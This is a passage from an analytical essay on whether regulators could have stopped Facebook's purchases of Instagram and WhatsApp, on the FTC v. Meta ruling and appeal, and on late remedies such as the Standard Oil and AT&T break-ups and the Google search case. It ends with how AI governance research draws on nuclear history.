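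In its original complaint, the FTC (2021) argued that the serious threats to Facebook came from such differentiated services, not from copies of Facebook, and that they were most dangerous when technology was changing. The shift to smartphones was one such change. Only 35% of Americans owned a smartphone in 2011, and Facebook had designed its service for desktop computers.

### What a young rival is worth

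A dominant company has a reason to pay more for a start-up than anyone else would. Suppose that Facebook will earn 100 if no strong rival appears and 60 if one does, while the rival would earn 30. Suppose also that a start-up has a one-in-five chance of becoming that rival. An ordinary investor would value it at 6, a fifth of 30. Facebook would value it at 8, a fifth of the 40 it stands to lose, even if it planned to close the start-up immediately.

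Buying the rival early would be cheaper and attract less attention. Once the rival was sure to succeed, its owners would want at least 30, and regulators would see two large competitors merging. Many merger rules also apply only above a certain turnover, which a start-up may not have reached. A regulator who worries mainly about mergers between large companies will therefore miss some of the purchases that matter most.

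However, a high price does not prove that the buyer wanted to remove a threat. Facebook already had a large advertising business, so it could expect to earn more from Instagram's users than Instagram could have earned alone.

### Instagram, 2012

Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger launched Instagram in 2010 as a photo-editing tool and social network. Facebook agreed to buy it in April 2012, paying partly in its own shares. Those shares then fell, and by August the deal was worth about $747 million, according to The Next Web (2012).

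Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) published its clearance, *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (OFT, 2012), on 14 August. The OFT looked at camera apps, since Facebook had just launched one, and at whether Instagram might compete with Facebook for advertising. According to The Next Web, the OFT doubted that it would, partly because Instagram had no revenue and its users spent too little time in the app to reveal much about themselves. The site thought the OFT had misunderstood why Facebook wanted Instagram, and pointed out that the photos carried location data. The lack of revenue was also weak evidence that Instagram wouldn't compete for advertising, since a young network often puts growth first, as Facebook later did with its own new features.

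In the United States, the FTC (2012) closed its investigation on 22 August by a 5–0 vote. It did not say which market it had examined or why it saw no problem.

Internal messages later made the thinking of Facebook's managers clearer. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had written in 2008 that "it is better to buy than compete". In February 2012, according to emails that a congressional committee released in 2020, Facebook's finance chief asked him whether the purpose of buying companies such as Instagram was to neutralise a potential competitor, acquire talent or integrate their products. Zuckerberg replied that it was a combination of the first and the third, then wrote again to say that he had not meant buying them to prevent competition. According to WSGR, an American law firm, the FTC alleged in its complaint that Facebook saw Instagram as an "existential threat" and paid a premium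 for that reason. The firm also notes that the complaint did not mention that the FTC itself had cleared the deal.

In a June 2024 court filing, the FTC said it had carried out "only a limited review" of Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp at the company's request, and that the company had not handed over relevant documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Withheld Information on Instagram, WhatsApp Deals, FTC Says* (2024). The agency was defending its lawsuit at the time, so it had an interest in saying this. It also could have demanded more documents in 2012 before deciding.

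### WhatsApp, 2014

WhatsApp had 600 million users when the European Commission decided on Facebook's purchase, but so little revenue that the deal fell below the threshold for EU review. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that three member states would have examined the deal separately, so Facebook asked the Commission to take the case. The US FTC let the deal through after a simple 30-day review.

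The European Commission's *Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook* (2014) sets out its reasoning for three markets.

| Market | Why the Commission saw no problem |
|---|---|
| Messaging apps | Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp were not close competitors, many people used both, and there were others such as Viber, Line and Telegram |
| Social networks | The two companies were at most distant competitors, and most of WhatsApp's potential contribution was people who already used Facebook |
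| Online advertising | WhatsApp sold no advertising, and plenty of useful data would remain outside Facebook's control |

The Commission considered network effects in messaging but decided that they mattered less than usual because the market was growing fast, a new app was easy to launch, and people could use several apps at once. Ocello and Sjodin (2018) found the same features in several of the Commission's other merger cases in digital markets. An EU court had also accepted, in a case over Microsoft's purchase of Skype, that large market shares in such a sector may be "ephemeral".

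The argument is sound but incomplete, and it can support the opposite decision. If a new service can grow alongside Facebook because people use both, then WhatsApp, which had already done so and reached 600 million people, was one of the few services that could challenge Facebook. The Commission mostly compared the two services as they stood in 2014. The FTC later argued that Facebook feared what WhatsApp might become if it built its own social network.

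Facebook had also told the Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. Its press release *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (European Commission, 2017) calls the breach at least negligent. The fine was about $122 million, roughly 0.6% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp.

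The fine did not affect the clearance. In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible, and still found no harm to competition, so correct information would probably not have changed the decision. It might have been more useful to make keeping the accounts separate a binding condition of the purchase, because Facebook could not then have linked them by changing WhatsApp's terms of service. But the Commission's rules allowed it to impose such a condition only if it found a competition problem for the condition to solve, and it treated privacy as a matter for other laws.

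### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can wrongly block a harmless merger, which loses whatever the two companies would have achieved together, or wrongly allow a harmful one, which may remove a competitor for good. Suppose that wrongly blocking a merger costs 1 and wrongly allowing one costs 10. If *p* is the chance that a merger will do serious harm, the expected cost of allowing it is 10*p* and the expected cost of blocking it is 1 − *p*. Blocking is the better choice when

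10*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/11,

or about 9%.

Even a small chance of serious harm was enough to justify blocking Facebook's purchase of Instagram. If a regulator in 2012 thought Instagram had a one in three chance of thriving outside Facebook and, if it thrived, a one in three chance of seriously limiting Facebook's power, then the chance of serious harm from the purchase was one in nine, or about 11%. The regulator should have blocked the purchase even while believing it was probably harmless.

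Suppose 100 mergers each have a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and that allowing a harmful merger causes a loss of 10 while blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 1. A court that requires harm to be more likely than not would allow all 100. If 20 turned out to be harmful, the total loss would be 200. Blocking all 100 would stop 80 harmless mergers, for a total loss of 80. The court's rule would therefore cause two and a half times the loss of a blanket ban, even though the court would be right about 80 of the mergers.

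However, nobody has measured the ratio of ten to one. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, which is the court's standard. Many founders and investors hope to sell their start-up to a large company, so frequent blocking might discourage people from starting new ones. If this made a wrongful block three times as harmful, the threshold would rise from 9% to 23%. Regulators also cannot estimate *p* precisely, and most start-ups never threaten a large company.

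The ratio also depends on whether a court can undo a merger later. If a court could reliably repair half the damage, the harm from wrongly allowing a merger would be 5 instead of 10, and the threshold would be 17%. The FTC kept this option open in 2012 by telling Facebook and Instagram that closing the investigation did not mean that no violation had occurred. Eight years later, it asked a court to undo the merger.

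### *FTC v. Meta*

In December 2020 the FTC voted 3–2 to sue Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the next year. The FTC alleged that the company had held a monopoly since 2011 in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It argued that Facebook had kept the monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by cutting off outside developers whose apps competed with it. In *Lawsuits Filed by the FTC and the State Attorneys General Are Revisionist* (Facebook, 2020), the company called the lawsuit an attempt at a "do-over". It said regulators had cleared the deals and then left them unchallenged for years while it invested billions in the two apps.

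In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because the agency claimed that Facebook had a market share of "60%-plus" without explaining what it had measured (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). He also dismissed a parallel lawsuit by a group of states, ruling that they had waited too long after the purchases to sue. The FTC filed a more detailed complaint that August, and the trial took place in the spring of 2025.

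Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The statute under which the FTC sued lets it seek an order against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. The FTC argued that proof of an old violation whose effects were still harming competition should be enough. He replied that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme" but that Congress had not enacted it.

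The next question was which apps competed with Meta's in 2025. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Meta wanted to add TikTok and YouTube. The usual test is whether a single owner of all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Since the apps are free, Boasberg asked whether the owner of Facebook and Instagram could profit by making them about 5% worse, for instance by adding more advertisements. If so many people would shift their time to TikTok that the change would be unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the market.

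No evidence measured this directly, as he acknowledged. He relied on what people did when an app became unavailable or less attractive.

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | They spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | Nine months later they spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram; in a comparison group of countries, the changes were zero and about 25% |
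| Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021 | TikTok gained the most extra use and YouTube came second; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025 | They spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use for four weeks and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. List scored each other app by dividing its share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. If YouTube had taken up 10% of someone's phone time and received 21% of the freed time, it would score 2.1. A score well above 1 suggests that people particularly favor the app as a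 substitute. For people who cut back on Facebook, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9.

The apps had also grown more alike. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent more than half their time on each app watching videos, mostly short ones made by strangers and chosen by an algorithm, much as on TikTok.

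Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. The FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% if YouTube was excluded, down from an estimated 58% in 2022. Courts have rarely found a monopoly when a company's share was below about 65 or 70%, so Meta would have won with or without YouTube in the market.

The FTC's main reply to the experiments was that people will leave even a good product for poor substitutes once its owner has made it bad enough. If Meta had already filled its apps with as many advertisements as users would bear, the slightest further worsening would send some users to TikTok, making it look like a closer competitor than it was. Economists call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after an American case about plastic wrapping. Boasberg answered that the fallacy could not explain why people whose TikTok stopped working went to Facebook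 and Instagram first. This is a good answer on whether the apps compete, though less conclusive on whether they compete hard enough to stop Meta from making its apps 5% worse. However, the FTC had offered no substitution measurements of its own.

### The appeal

The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal. Its spokesman said Meta's market power had been "on full display for everyone to see in 2020" (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Observers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn (Koenig, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, 2026).

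In its May brief, the FTC argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). The timing could matter a great deal because TikTok grew from 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020 to more than 170 million by early 2025. On Boasberg's reading, a company that can keep a case going for five years may escape liability because it no longer has a monopoly by the time of trial.

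The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours stronger enforcement, filed a brief criticising Boasberg's reliance on Meta's experiments. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia also supported the FTC in a brief led by the Texas Attorney General. Meta answered in August that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case in early October. Winning the appeal would not separate the companies, because Boasberg decided only that Meta has no monopoly now, and the FTC would still have to prove that the purchases were an unlawful way of keeping one.

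### Did competition arrive without the regulators?

Meta's supporters think the market solved the problem. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) attributes the lawsuit to "regulator's remorse". Meta's supporters have good evidence that TikTok hurt the company. As TikTok caught on, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta redesigned both of its apps to compete and spent about $4 billion in 2024 on its copy of TikTok's short videos.

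TikTok also avoided the network effects that were supposed to protect Facebook. A newcomer with no friends on TikTok still sees entertaining videos on the first day, so Facebook's 70-to-10 advantage with someone like Ana mattered little. The FTC had called this kind of differentiated rival the most dangerous in its complaint, which is awkward for the agency because it went on to define a market that excluded TikTok.

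TikTok entered the United States only in 2018, six years after Facebook bought Instagram. Judge Boasberg wrote that apps for friends and family may well have been a separate market in 2012, in 2014 and even in 2020, so his ruling does not show that buying Instagram and WhatsApp was harmless at the time. The competition Facebook now faces also depends heavily on TikTok. In India, where the government banned TikTok, people's time on Instagram roughly doubled compared with the other countries.

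A share of people's time is not a good measure of concentrated control either. More than 3 billion people use Facebook, and Meta alone decides what they may post there and how its algorithms rank it. Someone who watches TikTok in the evening may still depend on Facebook to reach relatives or a local group. The European Commission (2024) found that Meta was dominant in a market for personal social networks that covered at least the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours). Boasberg rejected a similar market definition a year later, though his case concerned the United States and US law.

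Regulators acted too late to use the law they chose, though Facebook eventually faced competition without their intervention. That competition was in entertainment, where TikTok was strong, and it did much less to give people another place to keep up with their friends.

### Would Instagram have become a strong rival alone?

Instagram earned $16.5 billion in the first half of 2022, almost 30% of Meta's revenue. It is unclear how valuable it would have become by itself, because Facebook supplied engineers, computers and a system for selling advertisements. However, the FTC alleges that Facebook "chronically deprived Instagram of resources", presumably to protect its older service. If that is right, an independent Instagram might have improved faster in some respects.

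In List's experiment, which Meta commissioned in its own defence, Instagram was the closest substitute for Facebook of all the apps he measured. Meta had spent 13 years making the two alike, so the result does not apply directly to 2012. Still, it suggests that a separately owned Instagram could have taken a lot of time away from Facebook whenever Facebook got worse.

Snapchat is the closest example of how Instagram might have fared on its own, because it turned down an offer from Facebook in 2013 and stayed independent. Facebook and Instagram then copied its best-known feature, posts that vanish after a day. Snapchat survived, but with tens of millions fewer monthly American users than either. Facebook could also have copied an independent Instagram's features, but it would have had to compete without Instagram's network, which it used against Snapchat. Instagram also already had a lead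 in phone photos that Facebook had failed to close.

Another large company might also have bought Instagram. That would have left Facebook with a rival, though perhaps a less determined one. A one-in-three chance of thriving outside Facebook therefore looks too low for an app growing so fast. It is harder to say whether a thriving Instagram would have limited Facebook's power. Two companies that made their money from advertising might have competed mainly to collect more data, since Congress had passed no general privacy law to stop them.

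### What the law allowed in 2012

The FTC had a more suitable law in 2012 than the one it used in 2020. The Clayton Act bans a merger whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so the agency would not have needed to prove that Facebook already had a monopoly. It could also have asked a court to pause the purchase while it prepared its case. Boasberg explains that the burden of proof rises as such a case goes on, and that a temporary order requires much less proof than the permanent one he refused in 2025. In a 2008 dispute over the grocery chain Whole Foods, one appeals judge thought the FTC had done enough by raising serious questions that deserved a thorough investigation.

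The FTC might still have lost. Judges had usually wanted strong evidence that a young company would have become a competitor, and Instagram had no revenue and no price that Facebook could raise. No American agency had brought a case quite like this one against a social network. But merging companies often give up when an agency sues, because a long delay can cost them more than the deal is worth. Facebook's messages about buying competitors would also have helped the FTC in court.

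The purchase of Instagram easily passes the first of the four tests for an open window, because suing to block a merger is routine. On the second, the FTC's commissioners voted unanimously not to challenge the deal, and nobody knows what a judge would have done. On the third, officials could not have foreseen Instagram's later revenue, but they could have known that it was growing quickly on phones, where Facebook was weak, and that Facebook saw it as a threat. They did not need a confident forecast if they weighed the harm each possible mistake would do. The fourth test is the least certain, since Facebook could have copied Instagram or bought the next promising app. Blocking the deal was a realistic option, with perhaps an even chance of surviving in court and a smaller chance of changing who controlled social media.

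By 2014 the regulators had less excuse. They had watched Instagram grow for two years, and Facebook was offering $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had hardly any revenue. The European Commission could have opened an in-depth investigation instead of clearing the deal within its initial 25 working days, and the FTC could have taken longer than 30 days. WhatsApp was less likely than Instagram to become a rival social network, but it already had 600 million users. If either regulator had stopped the purchase, a different company would have controlled their messaging service, even if it never competed with Facebook in anything else.

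## Can concentrated control be undone after the founding moment has passed?

Missing an early window matters less if somebody can undo the result later. The FTC tried to do so with Facebook and lost at trial, but American courts and the European Union have acted against several other companies long after they became dominant. The dates in this table are approximate because companies rarely become dominant in a single year.

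| Case | Dominant by | Remedy | Years between | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 1880 | 1911 | About 30 | Break-up into 34 companies |
| AT&T | 1913 at the latest | 1984 | About 70 | Separation of local telephone service from the rest |
| Microsoft | Early 1990s | 2001 | About 10 | Rules on how it treats PC makers and rival software |
| Google search | 2009 at the latest | 2025 | At least 16 | No exclusive contracts, and some data for rivals |
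| EU Digital Markets Act | Varies by company | 2024 | At least 15 for Google search | Rules of conduct for the largest platforms |

### Two break-ups

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870 and came to dominate American refining, partly through exclusive deals with railways and control of pipelines. The US government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving the trust that held the group together. The order was easy to carry out because the trust already consisted of separate companies. Its shareholders received shares in each of them, and 34 companies (38 by another count) became independent.

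The companies split from Standard Oil were not very independent at first. The same people owned all of them, and the refining companies were mostly too far apart to compete soon. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, argues that the break-up order came too late to matter. Standard's share of refining capacity had already fallen from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911, because it could not control the new oilfields in Texas, Oklahoma and California as it had controlled those in the East. By 1920 its former companies had about 50% of refining, close to the earlier trend. Crandall found no fall in crude oil prices that he could attribute to the break-up. Investors do not seem to have feared it much, since shareholders lost only about 8% relative to the market in the months after the suit and the two court decisions. He thinks the same order might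 have worked before 1900. Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft when he wrote this, but the figures on market share support him.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, looked at patents instead of prices and found a larger effect. Patents in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% relative to similar fields after the break-up. Because the early records had gaps, they had to identify oil-related fields from patents of the 1930s, so they may have picked fields that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

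AT&T provides better evidence. In the 1970s its Bell System employed a million people and had at least 80% of the American markets for local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. The government had sued it for monopolisation in 1913 and again in 1949. The second suit ended in 1956 with an order that AT&T license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Free patents were presumably of little use to a telephone maker if AT&T would not let it connect its telephones to the network.

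A third suit, in 1974, dealt with that problem. Rival long-distance companies and equipment makers could reach customers only through AT&T's local lines, and they complained that AT&T refused to connect them. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional ones on 1 January 1984. The regional companies had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not make equipment.

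The local companies soon began to buy equipment elsewhere. The share that they and AT&T bought from AT&T's own factories fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the settlement, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, or by about 1,065 patents a year until 1990. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, although the company produced as many important patents as before. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches.

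Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare*, accept that long-distance prices fell but credit only the equal-access rule, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could have imposed without a break-up. Canada did so in 1993, and competition developed faster there. This is a good argument about long-distance prices. But when the government sued, the FCC was trying to keep AT&T's rival MCI out of ordinary long-distance calls, so it was unlikely to impose such a rule. Equal access for long-distance companies also would not have given local companies a reason to stop favouring AT&T's equipment.

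The break-up was hard to supervise. The companies asked the court for 35 to 40 exemptions a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the court's supervision in 1996. Foreign manufacturers also gained from the open market. In 1978 the United States sold $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment abroad than it bought, but by 1988 it was buying $2.6 billion more than it sold. If an earlier break-up would have had the same effect on patents, the seven years between the suit and the settlement left the country with about 7,500 fewer patents.

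### Two companies that stayed whole

Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on ordinary PCs when Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered its break-up in June 2000. One company would have kept Windows and the other applications such as Office. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the order. Jackson had taken no evidence on remedies and had talked to reporters about the case, which made him look biased. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the reversal, also stresses that Microsoft was a "unitary" company that had not grown through mergers.

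The appeals court wanted a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong", as Chief Judge Ginsburg recalled in a later ruling. In November 2001 the government settled for rules of conduct. Microsoft had to disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows, and it could not punish PC makers for installing those programs. Supervision lasted until 2011. Windows stayed dominant on PCs, but people moved much of their computing to the web and phones, where Microsoft was weaker. It is hard to tell how much the settlement contributed to that shift, because there is no similar market without a settlement to compare it with.

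Google handled about 80% of American searches by 2009, but the Justice Department and 11 states didn't sue the company until October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Vaheesan's institute filed briefs supporting the government.

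When Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its Gemini chatbot app, according to Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*. Google must also let qualified competitors buy a one-time snapshot of some search data at marginal cost, according to press reports quoted in the blog post *Google Search Remedies*. But Google can still pay for default placement.

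The market changed during the case. No new search engine had appeared since the trial, but Mehta observed that tens of millions of people now asked chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine (Law Society of Ireland's *US court won’t force Google to sell Chrome*). He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also complained that choosing a remedy required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", according to Tech Policy Press.

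Both sides appealed. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, and they still disagree about how to carry out the remedies Mehta ordered. Six years after the suit began, it is too early to measure its effect on the market.

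### Rules instead of a break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer wrote in ProMarket (2023) that a break-up makes sense only if its benefits are large and no milder measure would achieve them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act is an attempt at a milder measure. Its obligations have applied since March 2024 to companies that the European Commission names as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers may not favour their own services in search results, and they must let people choose other browsers and search engines. Their messaging services must connect with smaller rivals that ask, much as Mitch Kapor had wanted large internet networks to do about thirty years earlier. The Commission can enforce these rules without defining a market and proving harm to competition in each case.

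In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and restricting developers in its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). This was the largest total for any company under the Act, but only about a day's revenue for Google's parent company. The more serious threat was periodic payments of up to 5% of Google's global revenue if it did not comply within 60 days (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*).

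The effect on users is much less clear. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) summed up the results in June as fines, delayed features and unclear benefits. Google told Rao that removing some of its travel results to comply with the rules had reduced bookings and cost European countries tourism revenue, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The Act has given people more options, but these do little to reduce a company's control if few people use them.

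### Where to cut

Crandall looked at 336 civil monopolisation cases that the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 ended with a company or association being split up or dissolved. In 43 of these, the firms had coordinated their prices, and in 17 they had grown by merger. Only three, including AT&T, involved a single company that had done neither.

Standard Oil could be split along existing legal boundaries because its parts were already separate companies. AT&T had both legal and physical boundaries, because its local companies ran the lines within a city and another division ran the long-distance network. Microsoft had no such boundaries, and Windows and Office were developed under one management. A former Justice Department lawyer told the ABA Journal that judges have traditionally been wary of dividing companies that grew internally.

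However, courts do not always break up a company just because part of it could be sold separately. Google could have sold Chrome, but Mehta found that it had not used Chrome to break the law. In a second case, about online advertising, the part that could be sold was much more closely connected to the offence. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had forced websites to use its software for managing adverts, which it had acquired by buying DoubleClick, if they wanted access to its advertising exchange. In a decision released in September 2026, she still refused to order a sale and told Google to open up its technology instead. American agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, even though each company had a part that it could have sold.

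### What waiting costs and what it teaches

Over time, other businesses come to depend on a dominant company. Mehta let Google's payments continue partly because stopping them would hurt the companies that received them. Political pressure also grows. The Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the official in charge of the AT&T case, to settle it, but he held out for a break-up. The European Commission fined Google in July 2026 while the United States was threatening new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026).

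Courts also have to choose a remedy for the current market, which may no longer resemble the one in which the offence occurred. In 1969 the government sued IBM for monopolising computers. It dropped the case in 1982, when IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969.

But regulators learn while they wait. A 2021 Atlantic article, reprinted by Majalla as *The US Didn’t Foresee How Facebook Would Behave*, argues that American regulators usually miss their first chance but have a long history of "getting it right the second time". By 2021 they could see what Facebook had done with Instagram, and fewer lawyers believed that a free service could not harm its users. The article overstates the history. It mentions Standard Oil and AT&T but leaves out IBM, and the FTC later lost the Facebook case it supported. Still, years of complaints about AT&T had shown the government exactly where the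 company was blocking its rivals, and therefore which part to separate.

Invented numbers can show how these effects combine. Suppose a company will stay dominant for 20 years unless someone intervenes, and the right remedy brings 10 units of benefit for each of those years that remains. Waiting improves the chance of choosing the right remedy but makes it harder to carry out.

| Year of action | Chance of the right remedy | Cost | Expected gain |
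|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 10 | 0.3 × 180 − 10 = 44 |
| 8 | 70% | 30 | 0.7 × 120 − 30 = 54 |
| 15 | 90% | 60 | 0.9 × 50 − 60 = −15 |

In this example, the best time to act is in the middle years. An early decision can still help by keeping later action easy. If the cost in year 8 had stayed at 10, the gain would have been 74. A binding condition that kept WhatsApp's accounts separate from Facebook's, for instance, would have made the two services easier to divide later.

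### What reopens a settled question

A court is one of the few bodies that can force a company to split up, but someone must first prove that the company broke the law. When judges have ordered changes in conduct instead, the results have often been poor. Crandall (2002), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reviewed ten prominent examples and concluded that some had imposed costs without achieving anything, while others had probably harmed consumers.

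A new law can cover many companies at once, and legislators can pass it without finding a past offence or waiting for a suitable case. But its supporters have to win a majority while the companies lobby against it, and a later legislature can reverse it.

A shock such as a war can change a market or an institution faster than a lawsuit can. In the late 1930s the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) supplied 90% of American aluminium, despite having settled a monopoly suit in 1912. During the Second World War the government built its own aluminium plants. It then transferred nearly all of them to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1955 Alcoa's market share was less than half its 1937 level, although no court had broken up the company. Crandall and Winston think rivals would probably have entered such a fast-growing market anyway, but the plants gave them a quick start.

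Shocks have also reopened questions about public institutions. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol on inspections, and Snowden's revelations helped end American oversight of the internet's root in 2016. But a shock can also end an opportunity for change, as when the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew Congress's attention away from privacy.

These cases support one half of the Collingridge dilemma fairly well, since changing an established industry was slow and expensive. Most late remedies did little, but late change was possible, and the most successful remedy came about seventy years after AT&T first faced a monopoly suit. Even that remedy could not recover what people had lost in the meantime, so early opportunities still matter, though less than they would if late action were impossible.

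The other half of the dilemma, that people cannot see the need for control while change is still easy, fits these older cases poorly. Standard Oil's methods were controversial almost from the start, and the government recognised AT&T's power early enough to sue in 1913. The main difficulty in both cases was getting an effective remedy, which better foresight would not have solved.

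## What can these cases tell us about AI?

Writers who want early rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from these cases, mostly the atomic ones. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the most powerful AI might need a body like the IAEA. Others have proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre.

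The Baruch Plan comes up in arguments for an international pause in AI development. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as an American offer to put a dangerous technology under world authority, which a fearful rival blocked in the Security Council. The Soviet Union did cast a veto there, but only in 1948, after the UNAEC had declared an impasse. The post's account makes the Soviet Union look solely responsible for the failure, but the order in which the two sides would have made concessions suggests that the terms were also a problem.

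### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and left out any that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory or that made no recommendation about AI. Her sample therefore probably favours works by people who found the comparison useful.

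She sorted the works into four problem areas.

| Problem | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Governing a technology in its first years | Fission research, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Spies got into Los Alamos, so a leading AI project should not count on a long head start in which to do its safety work |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence and arms races | If each power could sabotage the other's AI data centres, neither might dare to seek dominance alone |
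| International institutions | The IAEA, the NPT, missile treaties | Governments could control advanced chips much as they control fissile material |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz's main finding is that researchers can learn from the differences between nuclear technology and AI as well as from the similarities. The analogy gives them warnings about failed approaches and a vocabulary for describing rivalry. Working out why IAEA inspections would not suit software, for example, also teaches them something about AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it makes the analogy hard to refute. If similarities and differences both count in its favour, the number of works that found lessons is weak evidence that the lessons are right.

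The analogy also makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Drawing on Zaidi and Dafoe, Hatz concludes that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even if most of them fail. "Viable" seems too strong for the 1940s. After the shock of the bomb, plans for world ownership reached presidents, but the Soviet Union never came close to accepting any version of them.

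Hatz also reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals will likewise reject any AI plan that locks in one country's lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

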